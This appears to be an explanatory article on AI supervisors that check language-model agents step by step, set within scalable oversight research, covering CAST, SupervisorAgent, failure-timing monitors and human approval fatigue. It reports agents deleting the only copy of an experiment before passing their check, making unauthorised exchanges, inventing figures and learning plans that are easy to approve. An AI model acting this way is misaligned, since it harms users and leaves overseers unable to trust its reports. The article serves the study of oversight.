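# AI supervisors that correct an agent's work step by step, and their place in scalable oversight

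## What an AI supervisor checks, and why oversight has to scale

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search or a database query, and reading the results. An AI supervisor is a second model that checks those steps and can accept them, correct them or stop the run. Developers use supervisors because agents make mistakes partway through long tasks and often carry on regardless. AI safety researchers also study them because, if agents come to do work that people cannot check unaided, other models may have to do much of the checking. Good evidence that supervision improves an agent's work can be almost no help in predicting whether it would still do so if the agent were more capable than its supervisor.

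*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that takes a high-level goal, splits it into sub-tasks, acts through tools and revises its plan as results come in, while people check on it far less often than it acts. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with every plan, tool call, result and message in order. A step is one unit of that record that a supervisor can judge separately. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 trajectories. Runs averaged 28 steps on software repair and 33 on tasks in a computer terminal, and the longest reached 200.

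### Two heat pumps

Suppose a homeowner asks an agent which of two heat pumps, the Alder 80 or the Birch 80, uses less power in winter. (Both are invented.) The agent makes one mistake when it plans, another when it calls tools, and a third when it reports its answer.

The agent plans to find and compare the annual electricity use of both pumps, but the plan omits "in winter" from the user's question. A heat pump has to work harder as the air outside gets colder, and two models with similar annual figures can differ a good deal in January. A supervisor checking the plan against the question would object: "The user asked about winter, but this plan compares annual use. Look for consumption at low outdoor temperatures."

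Next, the agent makes a tool call that searches the manufacturer's site for the Birch 60, a smaller unit in the same range. The search returns a genuine data sheet, so no error message appears. The supervisor objects, "The question names the Birch 80. Repeat the search with that model number."

Finally, the agent reports that the Birch uses 1,900 kWh over the winter, but no page it retrieved contains that number. This is an unsupported claim, a statement that nothing in the trajectory's evidence backs, whether or not it is true. If the model made the number up, the claim is also a hallucination, the general term for content a model invents. The supervisor would answer, "No retrieved page gives 1,900 kWh. Find a source for the figure or delete it."

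Each of these objections contains corrective feedback, which is a description of what the step should have been rather than only a score or a verdict. A critic is a supervisor, or part of one, that explains in words what is wrong with a step. The mistakes are ordinary ones. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 14 error types from real agent runs, including subgoals that miss the task, wrong arguments in tool calls, and summaries that misrepresent their source.

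Catching these mistakes takes no knowledge of heat pumps. The supervisor only has to compare a plan with a question, one model number with another, and a figure with a few pages. It would need to know the engineering if the agent had found the right data sheet but then used a bad physical assumption to extrapolate the pump's efficiency from mild weather to hard frost. The capability gap, meaning how much more able the supervised model is than its supervisor, matters a great deal for catching that kind of error but little for catching the earlier ones.

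There is some evidence that the first sort is common. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A supervisor might have rescued many of these runs just by reading carefully, provided it read the right material. Wang and colleagues also warn that a checker working from the same evidence as the agent tends to miss the same errors. A supervisor shown only the agent's summary cannot tell that the 1,900 kWh had no source.

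### What the feedback is for

A supervisor's objection can go to three places, the most direct being back to the agent during the run. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks actions before they are executed. An action that passes goes ahead, and one that fails returns to the agent with the reasons, so that the agent can revise it. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), the critic first inspects a copy of the agent's environment, with instructions to read it but change nothing. The agent then receives a critique and a block of code, with the instruction to "run the corrected step as your next action".

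Feedback can also become training data. The model in training is usually called the student, and the model whose corrections it learns from is called the teacher. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) leave the student's wrong action in the record, add a message that it was wrong, and train the student to write the teacher's critique followed by the corrected action. After training, the student works without the teacher.

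Finally, the supervisor can give a score as a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A score carries less information than a correction. A low score on the search for the Birch 60 does not include the number 80, so the agent has to find the better search by trying others. A model trained to score each step in this way is called a process reward model.

The damage from a supervisor's mistakes depends on how its feedback is used. A bad correction during a run spoils that run, while one in the training data can teach the agent a habit that shows up in many later runs. If the feedback is used as reward, training can push the agent towards whatever the supervisor overrates, including reports that only look well sourced.

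### Judging results and judging steps

Outcome supervision judges only the final result of a run, while process supervision judges the steps as well as, or instead of, the result. In the reinforcement-learning terms of *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), process supervision gives a reward at each step, while outcome supervision reveals only the total reward for the whole trajectory.

With two heat pumps, an agent that guesses will name the right one half the time. Outcome supervision passes every lucky guess, along with the invented figure that supports it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured the same effect on grade-school mathematics. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong. One trained to imitate people's worked solutions did about as well, at 22.3%.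 But among the problems with correct final answers, 19.8% of the first model's solutions contained a wrong step, against 11.4% for the second. (The human raters often disagreed, so the size of that difference is uncertain.)

An agent's wrong step can do harm, unlike a wrong step in a sum. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent went on to pass its final check.

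### What checking each step is worth

Process supervision costs more, since someone or something has to judge every step. A simple calculation gives a feel for what it might buy. Assume that errors are independent and that a run succeeds only if all of its $N$ steps come out right. Let $e$ be the agent's error rate per step and $r$ the share of errors the supervisor repairs. Let $f$ be its false-alarm rate, meaning how often it objects to a correct step, and $s$ the share of false alarms that spoil the step. Then

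$$P(\text{success}) = \left[\,1 - e(1-r) - (1-e)\,f s\,\right]^{N}$$

Without a supervisor, an agent that makes errors on 1% of steps has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power 100) of completing 100 steps without an error. A supervisor that repairs 80% of errors cuts the effective error rate to 0.2% and raises the chance of success to 82%. If it also objects to 5% of correct steps, and a tenth of those objections spoil the step, the chance of success falls to about 50%, which removes most of the gain.

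False alarms matter so much because correct steps vastly outnumber wrong ones. A typical run of this kind has one real error and 99 correct steps, so the supervisor raises about five false alarms for each error it could catch. Under these assumptions, a false-alarm rate of about 8% would cancel the supervisor's benefit. Starting from a 50% success rate, halving the false alarms raises success to 64%, while repairing every error raises it only to 61%. The live supervisor's instructions in *ReplayRCA* (2026) include a warning that intervening on an agent that was going to succeed can break its work.

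Real errors are not independent, so the formula can mislead. Rahman and colleagues found that in software tasks, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. When errors cluster like this, more runs are free of errors than the formula predicts from the same average error rate, but the remaining runs are much harder to rescue. On *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of software requests, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single sub-tasks, which would imply a pass rate of about 35% on chains of 20 if errors were independent. It passed 72.7% of those chains, though part of the gap arises because the grader does not re-check every intermediate result.

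Agents also recover from some errors without help. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. If, for illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination at each step and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing at each step, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps without repair. If each contaminated step also has a 25% chance of repair, about 60% survive. In this model, unlike in the simple formula, faster repair lets more runs survive, which is a good argument for checking steps during the run instead of reading the log afterwards.

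### Why people cannot read every step

A person could do all this checking, but it would be slow. The benchmark that Rahman and colleagues released contains 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps. At a minute per step, one person would need about 740 hours, or more than four months of full-time work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that adding more human reviewers would not solve the problem of overseeing agents. They summarize their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. People who face one approval request after another stop looking closely at what they approve, a pattern known as approval fatigue. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Over time, they lose the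 skills they need for reviewing because they no longer do the underlying work. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less ready for a machine's failures as the machine does more of the work.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from developers' accounts of their own experience. Its claim about fatigue seems safer than its claim about lasting loss of skill in people who oversee agents. The paper also warns that if developers treat quick approvals as a sign of good work during training, agents may learn to write plans that are easy to approve without careful checking.

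They propose redesigning the human's job, with breaks, planted errors that test whether the reviewer is paying attention, and automatic pre-checks for properties that need no judgement. A pre-check could catch the wrong model number, but whether a plan answers the question is less clear-cut. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes automating far more of the oversight. It argues that careful human oversight of very powerful models will be too expensive to apply to every action, so a cheaper model should act as judge during training and as monitor in deployment. But the cheaper model will typically be weaker than the system it oversees.

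### Scalable oversight

Amodei and colleagues named this problem "scalable oversight" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it can satisfy those by sweeping the mess under a rug. They proposed ways to train with only a few careful evaluations, for instance by letting the robot learn which of the easier signals predict the user's detailed judgment.

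In that example, the user could tell a clean office from a dirty one but lacks the time to check. Later work added a harder case, in which the evaluator could not judge the work even with unlimited time. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, names both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating behaviour too complex for people to judge well. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) emphasise the second problem in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, which discusses "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Scalable oversight now covers both problems and means methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. Besides AI supervisors, proposed methods include debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which models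 help people evaluate other models.

An AI supervisor clearly helps with the shortage of time, but it is much harder to establish whether it helps with the shortage of ability. Researchers need a task that is too hard for the supervisor, yet they still need to know the right answer. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end.

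Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, in which people answered multiple-choice questions with or without a chatbot that often made mistakes. On specialist exam questions, people alone scored 57%, the model at its best scored 66%, and people working with the model scored 75%, against an estimated 90% for experts. On questions about a long story, with five minutes to answer, the corresponding scores were 49%, 67% and 77%, against about 94% for experts.

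So people working with an unreliable model did better than the model did alone. But participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removes one of the main difficulties. Someone overseeing a system that really knows more than they do would not be shown the correct answers.

### What a strong or informed supervisor can show

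The same objection applies to AI supervisors. If a supervisor is stronger than the agent or knows the answer, its success shows that correction works, but not that oversight scales. For example, a supervisor that has been given the Birch 80's true winter consumption can reject the agent's figure without opening any pages. The agent's report will improve, but we won't know whether the supervisor could have found the mistake without help. Facts given to the supervisor but not to the agent are called privileged information.

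This help mattered in the training experiments of Zeng and colleagues, where a teacher model saw reference solutions and grading criteria while it corrected three smaller students on customer-service tasks. When the teacher lacked that information, the students' success rate after training was 7.5 percentage points lower on average. They still beat their untrained versions, but the teacher was also a much larger model. In a separate test, the larger model used the privileged information to correct its own runs, so it was no stronger than the agent it supervised, and its success rate rose from 65.1% to 69.4%. Neither set of runs tests a supervisor with neither advantage, which is the case that matters for scalable oversight.

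Some AI supervisors work without seeing the correct answer but are trained on labels made with it. In *CAST*, the model that labels the training examples may see the correct sequence of actions, while the critic trained on those labels sees only what is available at the current step. Such a critic can be a fair test of supervision without the answer at hand, but it is a poor guide to tasks where nobody has the answers needed to make the labels.

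## Checking tool calls during a run: CAST and SupervisorAgent

Checking tool calls before they run can prevent mistakes that a later check can only help clean up, such as a customer-service agent refunding the wrong purchase. In CAST, a critic checks every action the agent proposes. SupervisorAgent needs fewer model calls because a supervising model reviews only the steps that a few fixed rules flag as suspicious. Besides adding model calls, both designs can ruin a sound run by interrupting it, and this has happened often in the experiments so far.

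### What the CAST critic reads and writes

Saeidi and colleagues use simulated customer-service tasks, in which an agent talks to a customer and looks up or changes records through tools. At step $t$, the critic receives the conversation so far ($h_t$), the latest customer message or tool result ($o_t$), the action the agent proposes ($a_t$), and the fixed list of tools and company rules ($\mathcal{K}$). It returns a written explanation and a verdict of 1 for a valid action or 0 for an invalid one. The critic judges the action by the information available to the agent at the time.

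An action is invalid if it has any of three faults. Hallucination covers invented arguments and unsupported assumptions, such as an order number that appears nowhere in the conversation. A domain violation breaks a company rule, for instance by exchanging an item before the customer has said yes. Wrong tool usage means picking an unsuitable tool, such as the one for cancelling an order when the customer wants to return it. The label that the critic learns to predict is

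$$y_t = \mathbf{1}\left[\neg f_{\text{hall}}(c_t) \wedge \neg f_{\text{domain}}(c_t) \wedge \neg f_{\text{tool}}(c_t)\right]$$

where $c_t$ stands for the four inputs and each $f$ is true if the action has that fault. One fault of any kind is enough to make the label 0.

A team of language-model agents produces these labels. One agent extracts the rules that apply to the current step, and another lists the tools that might suit it. Three checkers then each look for a different kind of fault, and a final agent combines their findings into an explanation and a verdict. The tool checker assumes that the action breaks no rule, and the hallucination checker assumes that the tool is right, which should keep one mistake from being flagged several times. The hallucination checker accepts a tool argument only if its exact value appears in the customer's messages, the tool results, the rules or the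 tool descriptions, and it treats doubtful cases as hallucinations.

The rule checker, the tool checker and the final agent also see a plan with the customer's full instructions and the actions that the task requires. This is the privileged information used to produce the labels. Their instructions forbid them to treat a detail in the plan as known before the customer has mentioned it. Saeidi and colleagues argue that they need the plan because the context of a single step often isn't enough to tell whether the action is right.

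Training has three stages:

- A Qwen3-32B agent attempts 500 retail tasks five times each, with another model playing the customer. This yields 2,500 trajectories, both successes and failures.
- The checking team labels every action in them. Saeidi and colleagues tried two models for this job and got better labels from the larger one, which has 122 billion parameters.
- Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learn from the labels to act as critics. The critics then check the agent while it attempts the same 500 tasks again, and the successful runs become training data for new 4B and 8B agents. These can work with a critic or alone.

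The critic used during a run is much smaller than the 32B agent it checks, but its training labels came from a model that was larger than the agent and had access to the answers.

### Succeeding every time

A shop needs an agent that handles the same request properly every time, so Saeidi and colleagues report pass^k, the chance that all of $k$ attempts at a task succeed. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed, then

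$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

An agent that succeeds in three of four attempts scores 75% on pass^1 for that task, 50% on pass^2 and zero on pass^4. (The similar-looking pass@k is much more lenient, since one success in $k$ attempts is enough.)

Without a critic, the Qwen3-32B agent scored 31.7% on pass^1 and 11.5% on pass^4. If every task had the same 31.7% chance of success, pass^4 would be about 1%. The agent must therefore solve some tasks much more reliably than others.

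### Critics that object too much

To compare critics, Saeidi and colleagues changed only the model that checked this agent. Three of the critics were general-purpose models given a prompt but no special training.

| Critic | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 17.9% | 6.3% |
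| CAST critic, 4B | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| CAST critic, 8B | 30.4% | 19.5% |

All three prompted critics did serious damage, although two of them are much larger than the CAST critics and GPT-4.1 was a leading commercial model. Their main fault was flagging valid actions. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 46.8% of actions and rightly passed 24.0%. These must be shares of all the actions it judged, because shares of the valid actions alone would add up to 100%. Valid actions therefore made up 70.8% of the total, and GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 66% of them (46.8/70.8). The same calculation gives 18% for the 4B CAST critic (13.6/75.8) and 15% for the 8B one (11.4/76.1).

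Given these figures, an agent also shouldn't fully trust an objection. Even if GPT-4.1 caught every faulty action, at least 62% of its objections would be wrong. For the 4B CAST critic, at least 36% would be. An agent that acts on every objection will spend a lot of time repairing actions that were fine, and Saeidi and colleagues saw conversations grow longer as the agent made needless revisions.

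The comparison may slightly overstate the trained critics' advantage. The checking team that labelled the training data probably also judged which actions were valid. If so, part of the gap reflects how well the CAST critics had learned that team's standards. But the success rates don't depend on those judgments, and they also favour the trained critics by a wide margin.

It is less clear whether a trained critic is better than no critic. The 8B critic's 19.5% with Qwen3-32B is doubtful, because the scores for this pairing are identical to those for the same critic with the fine-tuned 8B agent in all four test domains, at every $k$ from 1 to 4. Two such different agents are unlikely to match to the decimal sixteen times, so this is probably a copying error, and the 19.5% may not belong to Qwen3-32B.

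The 4B critic's results don't have this problem, but its gain on pass^4 comes almost entirely from Telehealth, which has only 20 tasks. Pass^4 there rose from 6% to 25%, or about four tasks. It rose by 1.8 points in Retail, stayed level in Telecom and fell by 3.2 points in Airline. The overall gain of 4.4 points is an average that weights the four domains equally, though they range from 114 tasks in Retail to 18 in Telecom. Weighting every task equally cuts the gain to about 2 points.

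In these runs, the agent used the ReAct format, writing a line of reasoning and then its action as text. Saeidi and colleagues also ran Qwen3-32B with its built-in function-calling format and no critic. This much simpler change did at least as well, averaging 31.7% on pass^1 and 19.2% on pass^4 across the four domains. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a critic is worth adding, though it is good evidence that training makes one much less harmful.

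### Newer critics have the same problem

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so current models might not fail as it did. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Kimi K3, as a prompted critic in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*. Their agents decide when to ask for advice, up to three times in a run, which should reduce unwelcome interruptions. Kimi K3 still lowered average success in 8 of 15 combinations of agent and task.

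Kimi K3's advice helped in some tests and hurt in others. With it, a Qwen3.8-27B agent fell from 74.4% to 62.5% on 20 airline tasks but rose from 50.3% to 59.7% on 40 retail tasks, though both tests are small. Weak agents benefited more often. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, the advice raised a 4B agent from 21.6% to 29.1% when the passages came with the question. When Kimi K3 was both agent and critic on the same questions, success fell from 38.6% to 30.2%.

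Polezhaev and colleagues then trained a 4B critic, called Caddie, without labelling any steps. They stopped a run at a random point and had the critic write 16 pieces of advice. The agent, which did not change during training, continued the task to the end with each piece. Reinforcement learning favoured the advice that led to success. Since the reward depends on what the agent does with the advice, a correct but confusing objection gets no reward.

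Caddie was trained alongside a 4B agent, yet its advice raised Kimi K3's score on the same MuSiQue questions from 38.6% to 51.0%. Scalable oversight needs small supervisors that can improve far more capable agents like this, but the gain is weaker evidence of useful advice because Caddie was trained on MuSiQue questions with known answers. Polezhaev and colleagues note that on simple tasks, a critic trained this way may just learn to solve the problem and tell the agent what to copy. Caddie's results on unfamiliar tasks are better evidence that it learned to give useful advice. A version trained only on question answering raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 74.4% to 78.1% on the airline tasks and from 50.3% to 58.1% on the retail tasks.

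### What the CAST critics catch

The CAST critics were much better than GPT-4.1 at detecting hallucinations, equal or slightly better at detecting rule violations, and roughly equal at detecting wrong tools. When the critics objected to a faulty action, the agent corrected it in 82–88% of cases, depending on the type of fault. This rate excludes faults the critics missed.

Saeidi and colleagues give an example of when an objection is useful. A customer wants to exchange a camera for the model with the most zoom. An untrained Qwen3-8B agent finds the right camera, then immediately requests the exchange and charges the price difference to a credit card, although the shop's rules require the customer's explicit agreement first. When the customer asks to use PayPal, it is too late to change the payment. The agent failed the task in all four attempts.

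In a run with the CAST critic, a fine-tuned 8B agent proposes the same premature exchange. The critic rejects it because the customer has not confirmed, so the agent then asks the customer, who chooses PayPal. This example shows how a correction works, but it doesn't show that the agent needed one, because the agent also solved the task in all four runs without a critic.

Another case shows that the critic can miss an error when the agent uses real values in the wrong places. A customer has a gas grill in an order that has not yet shipped and wants to swap it for the charcoal model from an earlier order. The agent reverses the two item numbers and asks the shop to replace the charcoal grill with the gas one. The critic approves, explaining that the agent has correctly identified both items. Both numbers appear in the conversation, so a test for invented values would not catch the mistake.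 Catching it requires working out which item is being replaced and which is the replacement, and the critic failed to do this even though it had all the information it needed.

### When the critic makes a trained agent worse

In several domains, the fine-tuned agents did worse with a critic than without one, although they were expected to work well with critics because they had learned from runs that included one. The table gives pass^4 for each agent alone and with the critic of the same size.

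| Domain | 4B alone | 4B with critic | 8B alone | 8B with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 16.5% | 9.6% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Telecom | 16.7% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| Telehealth | 30.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 25.0% |

Both sizes lost reliability in Retail, the one domain they had trained on. The 4B agent's pass^1 nevertheless rose in three of the four domains, including Retail, so it succeeded more often with the critic but less consistently. (The suspected copying error also casts doubt on the last column.)

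There are two plausible reasons. First, the fine-tuned agents ignored the critic's objections about half as often as ordinary agents did, which helps when the critic is right but also leads them to follow more of its false alarms. Second, an agent that has already learned from the critic's feedback probably makes fewer of the mistakes the critic can catch, while the false alarms continue. If so, a critic should become less useful as the agent learns from it, and developers would need to test the pair again after each round of training.

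More chances to revise didn't reliably help either. Saeidi and colleagues allowed between two and five rounds of revision after an objection. Qwen3-32B had its best pass^4 with three rounds and the fine-tuned 4B agent with four, while the number of tokens used (the units of text that models read and write) kept rising with each added round.

### Why an accurate alarm can do harm

It would be natural to blame all this on inaccurate critics. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, show that accuracy is only part of the problem. Suppose that a share $p$ of runs would fail without a supervisor. Let $R$ be the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and $D$ the share of would-be successes that it wrecks. The change in the success rate is

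$$\Delta = pR - (1-p)D$$

so intervention helps only if $p > D/(R+D)$. In a pilot on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, intervention rescued about 12% of failures and wrecked about 56% of successes. The threshold is then 82%. The agent was failing 89% of the time, so the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points, close to the 4.7 points that Vasudev and colleagues measured. At the same rates, an agent that failed only half the time would lose 22 points.

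The critic was a small model that predicted whether a run was going to fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it would give a randomly chosen failing example a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On HotPotQA, a question-answering test, the best version of this intervention left one agent's success rate unchanged and lowered another's by 2.3 points. The success rate of a third agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64.0% to 38.5%. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway, the best gains were between 0.5 and 2.8 points.

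Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the main limit is how well the agent can absorb a correction mid-run. They estimate that even perfect prediction of failures would gain only 4 to 8 points. That estimate probably doesn't transfer to CAST, because a bare alarm gives the agent no idea what to change. But the threshold applies to any supervisor, and supervision becomes harder to justify as agents improve. Unless $R$ rises or $D$ falls, a supervisor that helps today's agent will hurt a successor that fails less often, even if the supervisor is just as accurate.

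### SupervisorAgent reads only the suspicious steps

A supervisor can do less damage by intervening less often. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, built SupervisorAgent mainly to cut costs in systems where several agents work together. An ordinary program with no language model checks each step after the tool returns its result. The supervising model runs only if the program finds one of the conditions below.

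| Condition | What the supervisor may do |
|---|---|
| The step ended in an explicit error | Rewrite the result, give guidance or run a verification |
| The agent has made the same tool call several times in a row, or is due for a periodic check | Approve or give guidance |
| The result is longer than 3,000 characters | Rewrite the result |
| A helper agent has delivered its final report | Rewrite the report in condensed form |

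The settings vary with the task. On GAIA, a set of questions that call for web research and other tools, the filter checks for five identical calls in a row and schedules the periodic check every eight steps. If no condition is met, the step goes through.

The supervisor can take one of four actions. *Approve* lets the agent carry on, which may be right even when the agent is repeating a step, such as paging through a long table. *Provide guidance* adds a hint below the tool result. *Correct observation* replaces the result with a cleaned-up version. *Run verification* sends a question to a separate agent with its own tools and adds the answer. The supervisor cannot choose *approve* after an explicit error.

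On GAIA, with GPT-4.1 as the model for both the agents and the supervisor, SupervisorAgent cut average use per question from about 528,000 tokens to 371,000, a 29.68% reduction after counting the supervisor's own tokens. Average accuracy was 50.91% with and without it, though the supervised system solved two fewer questions at the middle level of difficulty and two more at the hardest. Each question took about 37% longer with supervision.

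Shortening long results accounted for almost half of the saving, which fell to 16% without it. When Lin and colleagues turned off error correction instead, accuracy fell to 47.9%, and when they turned off guidance, it fell to 48.5%. Those are differences of five and four questions out of 165, too few to say much about how well the supervisor repairs mistakes. The experiment does show that selective supervision can save money without lowering accuracy. The prompted critics in the CAST experiment, which read everything, did not achieve this.

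### A fluent invention raises no alarm

The filter checks for signs of trouble that a simple program can recognise, and an invented fact usually shows none of them. For example, the step containing the unsourced 1,900 kWh figure in the heat-pump report goes through by default, because the sentence is short, no tool has failed, and the agent is not repeating itself.

The periodic check might fall on the step where an agent makes something up, but the supervisor's task there is to judge whether the agent is making progress efficiently. An agent that has just produced a neat answer seems to be doing very well. The supervisor can ask for outside verification only after an explicit error, and a fluent invention doesn't cause one. When a helper agent delivers its final report, the supervisor's job is to condense it, so an invented figure may survive into the shorter version.

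The camera conversation shows that error messages can be a poor indicator of harm. Before the customer has given a name, the agent invents one and searches the shop's records for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The search finds no such user and does no harm. Later the agent makes the exchange without permission, and the tool returns a success message. A filter that relies on errors would flag the harmless search but pass the exchange that ruined the task. It couldn't have stopped the exchange anyway, because it checks a step only after the tool has run.

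A similar mistake occurs in a case that Lin and colleagues present as a success. The question asks about a story on the website of a company that makes dog harnesses. The supervised agent is already paging through the right company's 82-page blog when the supervisor tells it to search for the date instead, and it soon finds the answer. The unsupervised agent never does, because it identifies the wrong company and spends three long searches looking for that company's story, first on its website, then in archived pages and on social media. The supervisor saved a good deal of paging, but the decisive mistake in the unsupervised run was the wrong identification, which raised no error.

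The problem is likely to grow as agents improve. Lin and colleagues report that weaker models trigger error correction much more often because they make basic mistakes, such as malformed tool calls. They acknowledge that stronger models may trigger the filter too rarely if it isn't sensitive to their subtler logical errors. A more capable agent would then receive less supervision because its mistakes are harder to detect.

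Lin and colleagues warn that a supervisor rewriting very long tool results, some over 200,000 characters, may leave out important details or invent new ones. The agent sees the rewritten version instead of the original. If the supervisor introduces a false figure, the agent can quote it accurately, and a later checker that sees only the rewritten page will find the figure well supported.

### Letting uncertainty choose the moment

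Another possible trigger is the agent's own uncertainty, which might be present when the agent invents something, even if there is no error message. *From Uncertainty to Action* tests this idea on 1,864 runs by two agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. It replays each run from every step except the last, giving the agent one of four kinds of feedback and then letting it continue to the end. The resulting 82,000 or so alternative endings show what each kind of feedback would have achieved at each step.

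The experiment used 14 measures of uncertainty, most based on the probabilities that the agent's model gave to the words it wrote. Together they were moderately good at telling failing runs from successful ones, with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but poor at finding the step where feedback would help. The measures that best detected failing runs were not the best at locating those steps, and no single measure came close to putting a run's steps in the right order.

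The best moment for feedback was also usually not the moment of the mistake. In runs that feedback could rescue, the first step that a judge marked as wrong tended to fall in the last third of the run, while feedback helped most in the middle. Feedback right after a wrong step helped less than feedback after a correct one. This is a problem for any method that trains a supervisor to find faulty steps and assumes that it should intervene there. It is less of a problem for CAST, because the feedback in this experiment arrives after the step has run, while a critic that blocks an action beforehand can still prevent the damage.

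The proposed monitor, VoS (short for "value of steering"), learns from the alternative endings to predict how much feedback would help at each step. It intervenes only if the predicted gain passes a threshold, set in training so that the monitor disturbs no more than a chosen share of successful runs, between 5% and 30%. VoS improved the average score in all 12 combinations of test, agent and mode of use, by 7.8 points on average. The average gain was 6.9 points when VoS had to decide during the run, and 8.7 when it could wait for the run to finish and then roll back to the best step, which is possible only if the agent's actions are reversible.

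The kind of feedback made a large difference. These are the gains for the Gemma agent, in percentage points, when the monitor decided during the run. The tests involve operating simulated apps through code (AppWorld), doing household tasks (ALFWorld) and shopping (WebShop).

| Feedback | AppWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance based on notes about past failures | 4.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
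| Next action chosen by a stronger model | 1.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Critique with a corrected next action | 0.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| The agent's reflection on its own progress | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The guidance in the top row came from the agent's own model, which had read a summary of errors the agent made on other tasks. This guidance did better than help from a stronger model on all three tests. In these tests, knowing how the agent tends to fail helped more than extra ability. That is encouraging for cases where no stronger supervisor exists, though someone still has to know which earlier runs failed.

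Part of the improvement is luck, since an agent that repeats the second half of a run may do better without any advice. To account for this, the experiment restarts runs from the same steps with no message and subtracts the resulting change. During live runs on AppWorld, this left Gemma's gain at 5.1 points but reduced Qwen's from 1.1 points to zero. On ALFWorld, Qwen's gain fell from 18.6 points to 15.7.

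### Every step or only some

Checking a step and interrupting the agent are separate decisions. CAST reads every action but should interrupt only when it finds a fault, so its main weakness is its false-alarm rate. SupervisorAgent saves money by leaving most steps unread, but even a better supervising model couldn't correct the steps it doesn't read. *From Uncertainty to Action* makes the best case for interrupting only when needed. Qwen lost 9.9 points on AppWorld when a simple policy gave feedback once in every run, whether or not the run was going wrong.

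If reading every step costs too much, the consequences of an action are probably a better guide to which steps to check than error messages are. Seven of the Retail test's 15 tools change the shop's records. A critic that checked only those seven would skip the search for John Doe but still examine the camera exchange before it went through. It could also be stricter with those calls, since a needless question to the customer does much less harm than a wrong charge. It would not catch an invented figure in a research report, where the agent may never change a record and the harm comes from a reader believing what it wrote.

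## Checking plans and reports in research agents

A deep research agent answers a question by planning searches, reading the results and summarising them, often many times, before it writes a report with citations. Many of its mistakes happen before or after a tool call, in steps that a critic like CAST's would not check. A supervisor can check the plan by comparing it with the user's restrictions and with what the agent has already found. To check the report, it can split the text into individual claims and look for each one in the pages the agent retrieved. Both checks are mostly careful reading, so a supervisor may be able to do them for an agent more capable than itself.

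### Comparing a plan with the question

In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), a model reviews the whole plan before the agent starts. Among other things, it checks whether at least one step addresses each part of the user's request. A plan to compare the annual consumption of two heat pumps would fail this check if the user had asked about winter consumption. The model is instructed to approve any plausible plan and object only to a concrete defect that a different plan would fix, because models asked to find faults tend to find too many.

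The checker in *Prefix Executability* (2026) rejects a plan if a step cannot run because it names a missing tool, uses a value before any step has produced it, or skips a permission that the tool requires. A plan can pass these checks and still be a poor way to answer the question.

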